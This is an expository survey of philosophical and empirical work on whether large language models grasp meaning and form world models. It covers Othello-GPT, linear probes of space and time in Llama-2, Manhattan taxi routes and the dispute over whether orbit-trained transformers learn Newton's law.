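Searle assumes that the answers are perfect, whereas Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail eventually. Better test results therefore weaken the bear example but don't affect the Chinese room. The usual objection to Searle is that the person is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person does not. Searle replied that the person could memorize the rule book and would still understand no Chinese. Much of the Chinese room's force comes from imagining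 what the person experiences, so it applies most directly to conscious comprehension.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in a 2021 paper. They described a language model as joining linguistic forms according to probabilistic patterns, without reference to meaning, and warned against inferring understanding from fluent text. "Stochastic" means involving chance, so the phrase does not imply that a model only repeats sentences from its training data.

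Beckmann and Queloz associate the phrase with a stronger view, that models are n-gram counters on a huge scale. They compare this view to Blockhead, Ned Block's 1981 hypothetical machine that holds conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Induction heads are one reason to reject the idea that models work like a lookup table, because they can continue patterns in random tokens. But someone can reject that idea and still hold that a model's text has no meaning. Bender and Koller's position was also milder than the phrase suggests, since they thought BERT had probably learned an incomplete reflection of meaning.

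### Can relations among concepts supply meaning?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that words can have meaning without being connected to something outside language. "Justice" doesn't refer to an object, and "aphid-sized accordion" makes sense although no such thing exists. Even a postage stamp could be made of glass, too small to see, or entirely digital, so nobody learned the concept by surveying all possible stamps. Its role stays the same in each case: people pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered.

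This account is called conceptual role theory. Piantadosi and Hill's example from physics is f = m × a, which relates force, mass and acceleration without fully defining any of them. Text contains many such relations. On this view, the octopus lacks one part of the concept "coconut" because it doesn't know what coconuts look like, much as people once lacked part of the concept "water" because they didn't know its chemical composition.

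Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the word "and" as an example in their reply. Even if a model treats "A and B" as true exactly when both parts are true, an AND gate in a circuit has the same pattern, because its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The 1s could stand for true sentences, bright lamps or high voltages, and the pattern doesn't determine which. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine English*, a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on English* would end up with the same parameters as one trained on English, so nothing in the parameters could distinguish the two languages.

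English* is harder to construct than it sounds. If "rain" meant sunshine, "umbrella", "wet" and "cloud" would also need new meanings that kept every relation in the text intact. An experiment by Patel and Pavlick, which van Duijn and colleagues describe, suggests how much these relations contribute. After seeing a few examples of direction words such as "left" and "north" in a grid world written as text, GPT-3 could use other direction words correctly. It could do so even when the whole world was rotated, but not when the directions were scrambled. GPT-3 had evidently learned the relations among the directions from text, and needed only a few examples to match the words to the grid. But the grid was also text, so the result does not show that GPT-3 linked the words to anything outside language.

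### Can a model inherit reference?

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, keep the link between meaning and reference but deny that a model's input is mere form. If ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", they have said nothing. When Luke, a logic student, texts the same sentence, he has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved this. Luke's only information about Peano is one mistaken sentence, and he couldn't tell Peano from Gödel. His word still refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

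Many people likewise can't tell an elm from a beech, but if they point to an elm and call it a beech, they are wrong about beeches. This view of reference, called externalism, comes from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. The text a model trains on has the same kind of history as the sentence Luke read. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore ask whether a model belongs to the language community in the relevant sense, and they leave the question open.

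Mandelkern and Linzen's argument conflicts with Bender and Koller's less than it seems to. Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn what words refer to, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the words it produces refer to anything. When the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment uses the word "coconut", the word could refer to coconuts even if the octopus would not recognize one.

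Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that history is not enough. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they heard it from. If someone hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark, their new use of it does not refer to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models cannot have such intentions, even implicit ones. One of their reasons is that a model represents "bat" by the same vector whether the word means the animal or the sports equipment.

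That is true only of the embedding at the bottom of the network. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, explain that attention can remove the animal-related features from the vector if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, makes the same point about "play" in "the children play" and "theatrical play". A vector that depends on context is not necessarily an intention, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye need a different reason to rule out intentions. Their other reason is that training rewards only predicting tokens, so if a model intends anything, it intends to predict tokens. Mandelkern and Linzen warn against holding models to a higher standard than children, whose words refer even though they can't explain what they intend.

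If a model's outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why they are useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by treating the text as if a competent speaker had written it, and often learn something true this way. So for someone who asks a model if any mammals can fly, it makes little practical difference whether the answer has meaning.

### Does good prediction require a model of what produced the text?

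Another reply is to reject the third premise, that form carries too little information. What people write depends on facts about the world and on what they are thinking. A network that represents these causes should predict the next token better, so training, which lowers the loss, should favor such networks.

Both sides describe text as a projection, like a shadow, of something richer. Bender and Koller think it is hopeless to reconstruct communicative intents from text alone, but Piantadosi and Hill think a partial reconstruction is possible. They point out that gravity produced the moon's movements, so astronomers could work out a theory of gravity from those movements. Mathematicians have also shown that a single series of measurements can be enough to recover the shape of a process with many dimensions.

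Beckmann and Queloz give an example from language. Writers may refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, as San Francisco's most famous landmark, or as an orange bridge. A network that links all these descriptions to one internal representation can use what it learned from text containing one description to predict the text that follows another. Researchers at Anthropic found such a representation in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they set it to an extreme value, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge.

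Memorization can't replace this kind of generalization when there are too many cases. There are 810,000 addition problems with two three-digit numbers, and a large network could store all the answers. With two ten-digit numbers, there are about 8 × 10¹⁹. A model that solves these reliably must use something more compact than a table, though not necessarily the method taught in school. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a study in which models did arithmetic with many narrow rules, each for a particular numerical pattern.

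The argument therefore makes it likely that models learn useful regularities, but not that they learn the true causes. Experiments have had mixed results. A network trained on Othello moves represented the board, while one trained on planetary orbits predicted them accurately without learning a force law that generalized as Newton's does.

Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, doubt that an accurate internal model is enough for understanding. They use Douglas Hofstadter's thought experiment of a computer built from dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. If the input is 641, a certain domino never falls. A model that tracks every domino can predict this and explain it by the fact that the neighboring dominoes don't fall either, but the better explanation is that 641 is prime. One could add "641 is prime" to what the model tracks, but Gupta and Pruthi object that the idea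 of a world model would then be so broad that it would be hard to test.

They make a similar point about mathematical proofs, which a reader can check step by step without seeing why the steps come in that order. They don't deny that an AI system could understand such things. Beckmann and Queloz treat grasping a principle as a higher level of understanding than knowing facts, so the two papers differ mainly over how much to include in an internal model.

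### Training on images or through action

Bender and Koller's argument no longer applies when the training data connect words to things, as captioned images do. Adding a separate set of photographs isn't enough. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on English text and unlabeled photos, with nothing to link the two, and expect it to fail when asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

Acting in an environment can also give a model feedback on how it uses words, as van Duijn and colleagues note. An agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback on its use of the word "delete". But this feedback reaches the model mostly as text, and it changes the model's parameters only if developers later train it on a record of what happened. As far as van Duijn and colleagues know, nobody has tested whether acting in an environment changes how a model represents concepts.

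Adding images has helped less than one might expect. According to van Duijn and colleagues, models that process images have struggled with relations as basic as "left of" and "under", and many of these problems remain. Text can also make up for some missing experience. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which someone finds a transparent bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 failed to recognize that the person would know what was inside. In later experiments, many errors of this kind disappeared when the text explained what "transparent" implies.

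Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn, citing a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Television combines speech with pictures, so if the same held for machines, captioned images would not be enough either, and a model would need to interact with people. But children hear far less language than a model is trained on, so this evidence does not show what can be learned from trillions of words.

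Some critics think that neither images nor action would help a language model understand. Searle considered a robot with a camera and a person inside, and argued that the camera would only give the person more symbols. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that transformers can process images, proteins and brain scans as well as text, but always as numbered tokens, without any information about what the numbers stand for.

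### Potemkin understanding

Even if behavior counts as evidence of understanding, exams designed for people may not show whether a model understands a concept, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. Exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong. A few well-chosen questions, which the paper calls a keystone set, can therefore show whether a person has understood. A model might answer those questions correctly and still get others wrong in ways no person would.

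Let f(x) be 1 if the model accepts x as a valid use of a concept and 0 if it does not, and let f* be the correct interpretation. The model has Potemkin understanding, named after the sham villages, if

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in the keystone set, but f ≠ f*

GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but then failed to complete a poem in it. When asked about the result, it correctly answered that the words didn't rhyme.

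Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40 percent of the time both when asked for a new example and when asked to edit one. When judging whether an example was valid, they were wrong about 27 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The reported failure rate for this task is 0.55 because it is scaled so that 1 means guessing.

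Models also judged examples they had written themselves. On a scale where 0 means full consistency and 1 means guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. DeepSeek-R1 still failed 52 percent of the editing tasks, so consistency did not guarantee correct use.

The forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students often memorize definitions and pass exams without understanding the subject, so a correct definition is not a reliable sign of understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. When they also required models to judge several examples correctly, success on further examples improved only modestly. But they did not test people on the same tasks, and only gave examples of mistakes they thought nobody who understood the concept would make. The models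 they tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also several generations old.

The formal definition is also very strict, because a single wrong answer anywhere makes f different from f*. Keller and Eisenmann argue more generally that failures prove a lack of understanding only if understanding is all or nothing. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that a model's ability to define a concept is a poor guide to how well it will apply that concept.

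Newer evidence is similarly ambiguous. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that six models were much better at spotting mistakes in definitions than at recognizing correct definitions. The paper attributes this to superficial knowledge of how terms are related. But a model that tends to reject the definitions it is shown would produce the same pattern even if it knew the terms well.

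On some tasks, language models fail more often when the right answer is an improbable piece of text. McCoy and colleagues report that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 percent of the time when the solution was a probable sentence, but only 13 percent when it was an improbable one. Reasoning models do much better, though the effect has not disappeared.

Other failures concern memory. Models that learned "A is B" in training often can't produce "B is A", so they may name a celebrity's parent correctly but fail to name the celebrity when given the parent. When the fact is in the prompt, they can easily use it in either direction.

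## World models: what has been found inside trained transformers

A network that predicts well may represent whatever produced its data, but good predictions alone don't prove it, so researchers have to look inside. They have done this mostly with small transformers trained on games, routes or planetary orbits, because they can calculate the true state of such simple worlds at every step. Some of these networks represent the state accurately and use it. Others predict almost perfectly, then fail when researchers adapt them to a closely related task.

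### What counts as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that experiments can test. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a living room, a camera turns it into an image, and a network turns the image into commands for the motors. The network contains a world model if a simple function can read a simplified state of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan, off the activations of some layer. In symbols,

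φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Here w is the state of the world, α is the camera, f₁ is the network up to that layer, g is the function that reads the activations, and φ(w) is the robot's true position on the plan. Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately. The function g has to be simple, usually linear, because a complicated one could compute the position itself.

Further conditions exclude trivial cases:

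- The world model is learned if no equally simple function can read the same state directly off the input.
- It is emergent if no simple function can read the state off the output. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative obviously has to represent sentiment. (This sense of "emergent" has nothing to do with sudden jumps in ability.)
- It is causal if changes to the represented state change the output accordingly.

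A table of associations can produce perfect answers without meeting this definition. A tic-tac-toe program, for example, could store the board that results from every possible sequence of moves and look up the right one. The definition requires only a representation of the current state, not the ability to simulate what an action would do. A world model can also be local, meaning it works for only some inputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that local world models are the most anyone will find in general-purpose systems.

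### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model trained to predict a known quantity from a network's activations. To probe for latitude, researchers run thousands of place names through a language model and record the activation vector at the last token of each name. They then fit one weight for each entry of the vector, so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the true latitude, and test the probe on other places. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the average.

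A high probe score shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Suppose the activations for a town are (2, 5, 1), and ten times the first entry always gives the latitude. If the later layers use only the other two entries, the probe predicts latitude perfectly even though the entry it reads has no effect on the output. Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, so some combination of them can easily track a simple fact by accident.

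Researchers can intervene on a network's internal values to test directly whether it uses the information they contain. In this example, they would change the first entry from 2 to 3 and check whether the network responds as if the town were ten degrees farther north. Its response would not change. In an early success, researchers found a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. When they fixed the neuron at one value, the network wrote positive reviews, and at another it wrote negative ones.

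### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another disc of the same color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares played, such as "C5", not the rules or the board.

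After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before. Memorization can't explain this. When the researchers removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02 percent.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent when the same kind of probe was used on an untrained network. They concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

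Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model represents discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, whereas the linear probes had been trained to predict "black" or "white". A black disc switches between "mine" and "yours" at every turn, so a linear probe for "black" would need opposite weights on alternate turns. With the relative labels, linear probes were 99.6 percent accurate, or wrong on about one square in every four boards.

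Both teams also changed the represented board and compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the new board. Nanda and colleagues added a vector that pointed toward "mine", "yours" or "empty". The table gives the average number of legal moves missed plus illegal moves predicted.

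| Change to one square | No intervention | Gradient descent | Added vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove the disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues also tested boards that no legal game can reach. Errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, even though the model could not have memorized moves for these positions.

Researchers have identified part of the mechanism. Attention heads in the first layer pass on information about which squares players have already used, which raises a probe's accuracy at identifying empty squares from 76.8 to 98.9 percent. Some heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's.

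Othello-GPT thus seems to meet all the conditions for a learned, emergent and causal world model. It shows that next-token training can produce one, but Othello is a favorable case because the board has only 64 squares and the rules are exact, whereas text describes a vast world incompletely and sometimes wrongly. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned similar representations of the board. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one network design, but it doesn't show whether the result extends beyond Othello.

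### Maps and dates in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a literal map of the world in Llama-2, a family of models trained on ordinary text. They ran tens of thousands of names through the models and fitted linear probes to predict locations and dates. The table shows R² on names not used to fit the probes.

| Quantity | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
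|---|---|---|
| Locations worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Locations in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Locations in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Years in which historical figures died | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 |

More complicated probes did hardly any better. Adding a request for the location to the prompt also made little difference, so the information seems to be present whenever the name occurs.

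But the geometry might come from the probe. If a model represented only which country a place is in, a probe could assign each country its average latitude and longitude and draw a decent map. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to the place's true location than it put the place itself. For the largest model, this share rose from 7 to 16 percent when the country was left out, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The probes generally put the missing countries in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents geography.

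Li, Viégas and Wattenberg raise a different doubt about the map in Llama-2, which may not meet the condition that a world model be learned. Texts tend to mention nearby places together, so counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map.

There is some evidence that the models use these representations. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model that tracked release dates. When they fixed its activation at different values, the model predicted different decades after a prompt such as "was written in 19". But this result covers only one neuron and one kind of prompt, and they only conjecture that such representations belong to a larger causal world model.

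*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used the same data and found curved representations of time and space in Llama-2. Straight directions may therefore capture only part of how the model represents a date or a place.

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied how a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters represents spatial relations between objects. They used sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and found a direction in the activations for each relation. Within a small subspace of the activations, the sum of the directions for "above" and "left" pointed almost the same way as the direction for "diagonally above and left". The average angle between the sum and the diagonal's own direction was 6 degrees for the four diagonals in a plane, and rose to about 20 degrees when the researchers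 included "in front" and "behind". In the full activation space, the average for the four diagonals was 67 degrees.

Tehenan and colleagues then added these directions to the activations and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 74 percent of cases. "Above", "below" and "left" worked every time, "right" 79 percent of the time, "in front" 62 percent and "behind" only 5 percent. The successes are less conclusive than those in Othello, because adding the direction for "left" might only make the word "left" more probable. A better test would ask a question whose answer depends on the object's position but doesn't name the direction.

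### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real Manhattan taxi rides. The models learned to give good directions. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' output looked little like Manhattan, and the directions broke down when the researchers introduced detours. They concluded that the models' internal maps were incoherent.

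*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reexamined this result and found an accurate representation of the intersections and streets inside the model. Interventions showed that the model uses it to navigate. The failure seems to lie in the mechanisms that locate the model's position on the map and guide it along a route. A model that tracks its position incorrectly can output turns onto streets that don't exist, so a map reconstructed from its routes can be wrong even when its internal map is accurate.

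Earlier work had suggested the same. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reran the taxi test with 48 layers instead of 12. The extra depth improved results substantially, while wider layers hardly helped. This would be expected if the difficulty is keeping track of position, since each turn depends on where the last one led and a transformer has only a fixed number of layers for such sequential steps. The paper also dropped the test's requirement for routes longer than those in training, because that requirement could make a planning error look like an error in the map.

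The original finding about detours still matters to anyone who wants reliable directions, but the explanation has changed. Behavior alone can't show whether a model has a bad map or is using a good one badly. The same is true when a language model gives contradictory answers about a subject.

### The orbit dispute

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also applies to other problems:

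F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would make the same step from Kepler to Newton.

They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometers wide. The model's predictions on new solar systems were excellent, with an R² above 0.9999.

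#### Testing what a model learns next

Instead of reading activations, Vafa and colleagues used an inductive-bias probe, which tests how a model generalizes from a few examples of a new task. They illustrate it with a walker on a line of five positions. Starting at position 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on a small number of labeled sequences, and repeat this with many different labelings. A model whose generalizations depend on position should do two things:

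- give the same label to sequences that end at the same position;
- give different labels, in some of the repetitions, to sequences that end at different positions.

On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for telling different ones apart. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92.

For the orbit model, the new tasks depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, which determine how the planets move next under Newton's laws. The model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

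Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force. They then used a program that searches for a formula to match these predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which doesn't even contain the distance. A simple method that had access to the true masses and positions led the same program to Newton's law every time, so the data were sufficient. The strange formulas needn't be what the network computes, since a formula search will return something for any set of numbers. They do show that its predictions didn't follow one consistent law.

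#### The reply

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to choices in the setup and made three changes:

1. They replaced the 7,000 bins with continuous coordinates. Each bin starts with a random embedding, so the network has to learn from the data that bins 3,000 and 3,001 are neighbors. In Vafa and colleagues' trained model, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the embeddings with an R² of only 0.86. In a simpler experiment, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.
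2. They added noise to the past positions during training. With continuous coordinates, small errors otherwise build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. The noise teaches the network to correct them.
3. They cut the context length from 100 positions to 2.

Two positions are enough because they give the planet's velocity. If it moves from 10.0 to 10.9 along one axis, it would reach 11.8 without any force. If it reaches 11.7 instead, gravity accounts for the difference of −0.1. For a short time step Δt,

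next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes for the force and for the shape of the ellipse:

| Context length | R² for force | R² for ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 positions | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network's activations encoded Newton's force when the context was short and Kepler's ellipse when it was long. The long-context models predicted more accurately, even though the ellipse explains less than the force, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

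#### How far the reply goes

Liu and colleagues explain much of the failure, but they used a different test. They showed that linear probes can recover force from the activations. Vafa and colleagues had tested whether a model fine-tuned on new tasks would apply Newton's law, which the probe results don't establish. The simulations Liu and colleagues used were also simpler, with one planet at a time and the same central mass in every orbit, so a network could predict the orbits without learning how force depends on mass.

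Finding the force in the short-context model is also less surprising than it sounds, because a network given only two positions can hardly predict the third accurately without computing something close to the acceleration. By the equation above, the acceleration is almost a linear function of the two input positions and the predicted one.

According to both papers, accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a Newtonian model. Models trained on text may have the same problem with numbers that the orbit model had with bins, since neighboring numbers, once tokenized, also start with unrelated embeddings. The third change has no practical equivalent for language models, because they need a long context. Unlike the orbit model, however, language models have been trained on physics textbooks that state Newton's law.

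Vafa and colleagues tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. They gave each model the path of a planet and the force at 10 of 450 points, then asked it to predict the remaining values without telling it that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and it measured whether the models would recognize an unlabeled quantity, not whether they could apply Newton's law when asked to.

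### Collections of partial rules

A network can combine many narrow rules that each work in some situations, without containing a complete world model or a table of memorized answers. According to 2024 studies cited by Vafa and colleagues, both Othello-GPT and language models doing arithmetic use a "bag of heuristics".

Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs of this in Othello-GPT. If the model always worked out the board first, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes appeared first, and more often toward the end. As the board fills up, each empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough, such as checking whether an empty square is surrounded by the player's own discs. Yet changing the represented board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, with an average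 of only 0.11 errors, so the model seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

The inductive-bias probe gave similar results for Othello. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to label positions, the models tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. Some models fine-tuned to output the whole board got squares wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the true one. This is natural, because next-move training rewards only the distinctions that affect which moves are legal.

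Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the models don't use the board as a basis for new tasks seems too strong. In another of their experiments, models had to identify whether black or white had more discs. The transformer pretrained on Othello was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for an identical one without pretraining. The model had evidently learned a lot about the board from pretraining, even if it didn't treat identical boards the same way in every new task.

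Beckmann and Queloz expect such mixtures in language models too, with general mechanisms and crude shortcuts working in parallel. They also describe cases in which the balance shifts during training. In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples, appears to make no progress for a long time, and then suddenly starts to solve new cases. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, as a compact rule replaces the stored examples.

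A model's correct answers on familiar cases are weak evidence that it will answer unfamiliar ones correctly. It may have used a general mechanism for some answers and a shortcut for others, and only the shortcuts are likely to fail when conditions change.

### Why a world model is not yet understanding

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend asking whether a network has a world model instead of whether it understands, because experiments can answer the first question. Gupta and Pruthi hold that understanding requires more than a world model, and they extend their domino computer argument to physics.

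Gupta and Pruthi's example is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, in which electrons can occupy only certain orbits and emit light when they jump from one to another. A person or a program could simulate every jump correctly without knowing that Bohr restricted the orbits to explain why atoms emit light only at particular frequencies. Gupta and Pruthi follow the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that someone who doesn't know this problem doesn't understand the theory as a solution to it.

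Their example for mathematical proofs is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares, as 13 is 4 + 9. Many mathematicians can check the proof but struggle to understand it. Understanding it would include identifying the key step and explaining why anyone would try it.

These standards are demanding, since a taxi driver can understand the layout of Manhattan without knowing why its planners chose a grid. The training text of language models also covers the problem Bohr was trying to solve, so the models might represent both the problem and the orbits.

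A more basic gap in the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg is that it covers only the current state of the world. The long-context orbit models represent the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, and they predict ordinary orbits better than the models that represent force. But if a passing star pulled the planet off its path, the old ellipse would no longer describe the orbit, and predicting the new path would require a law of force.
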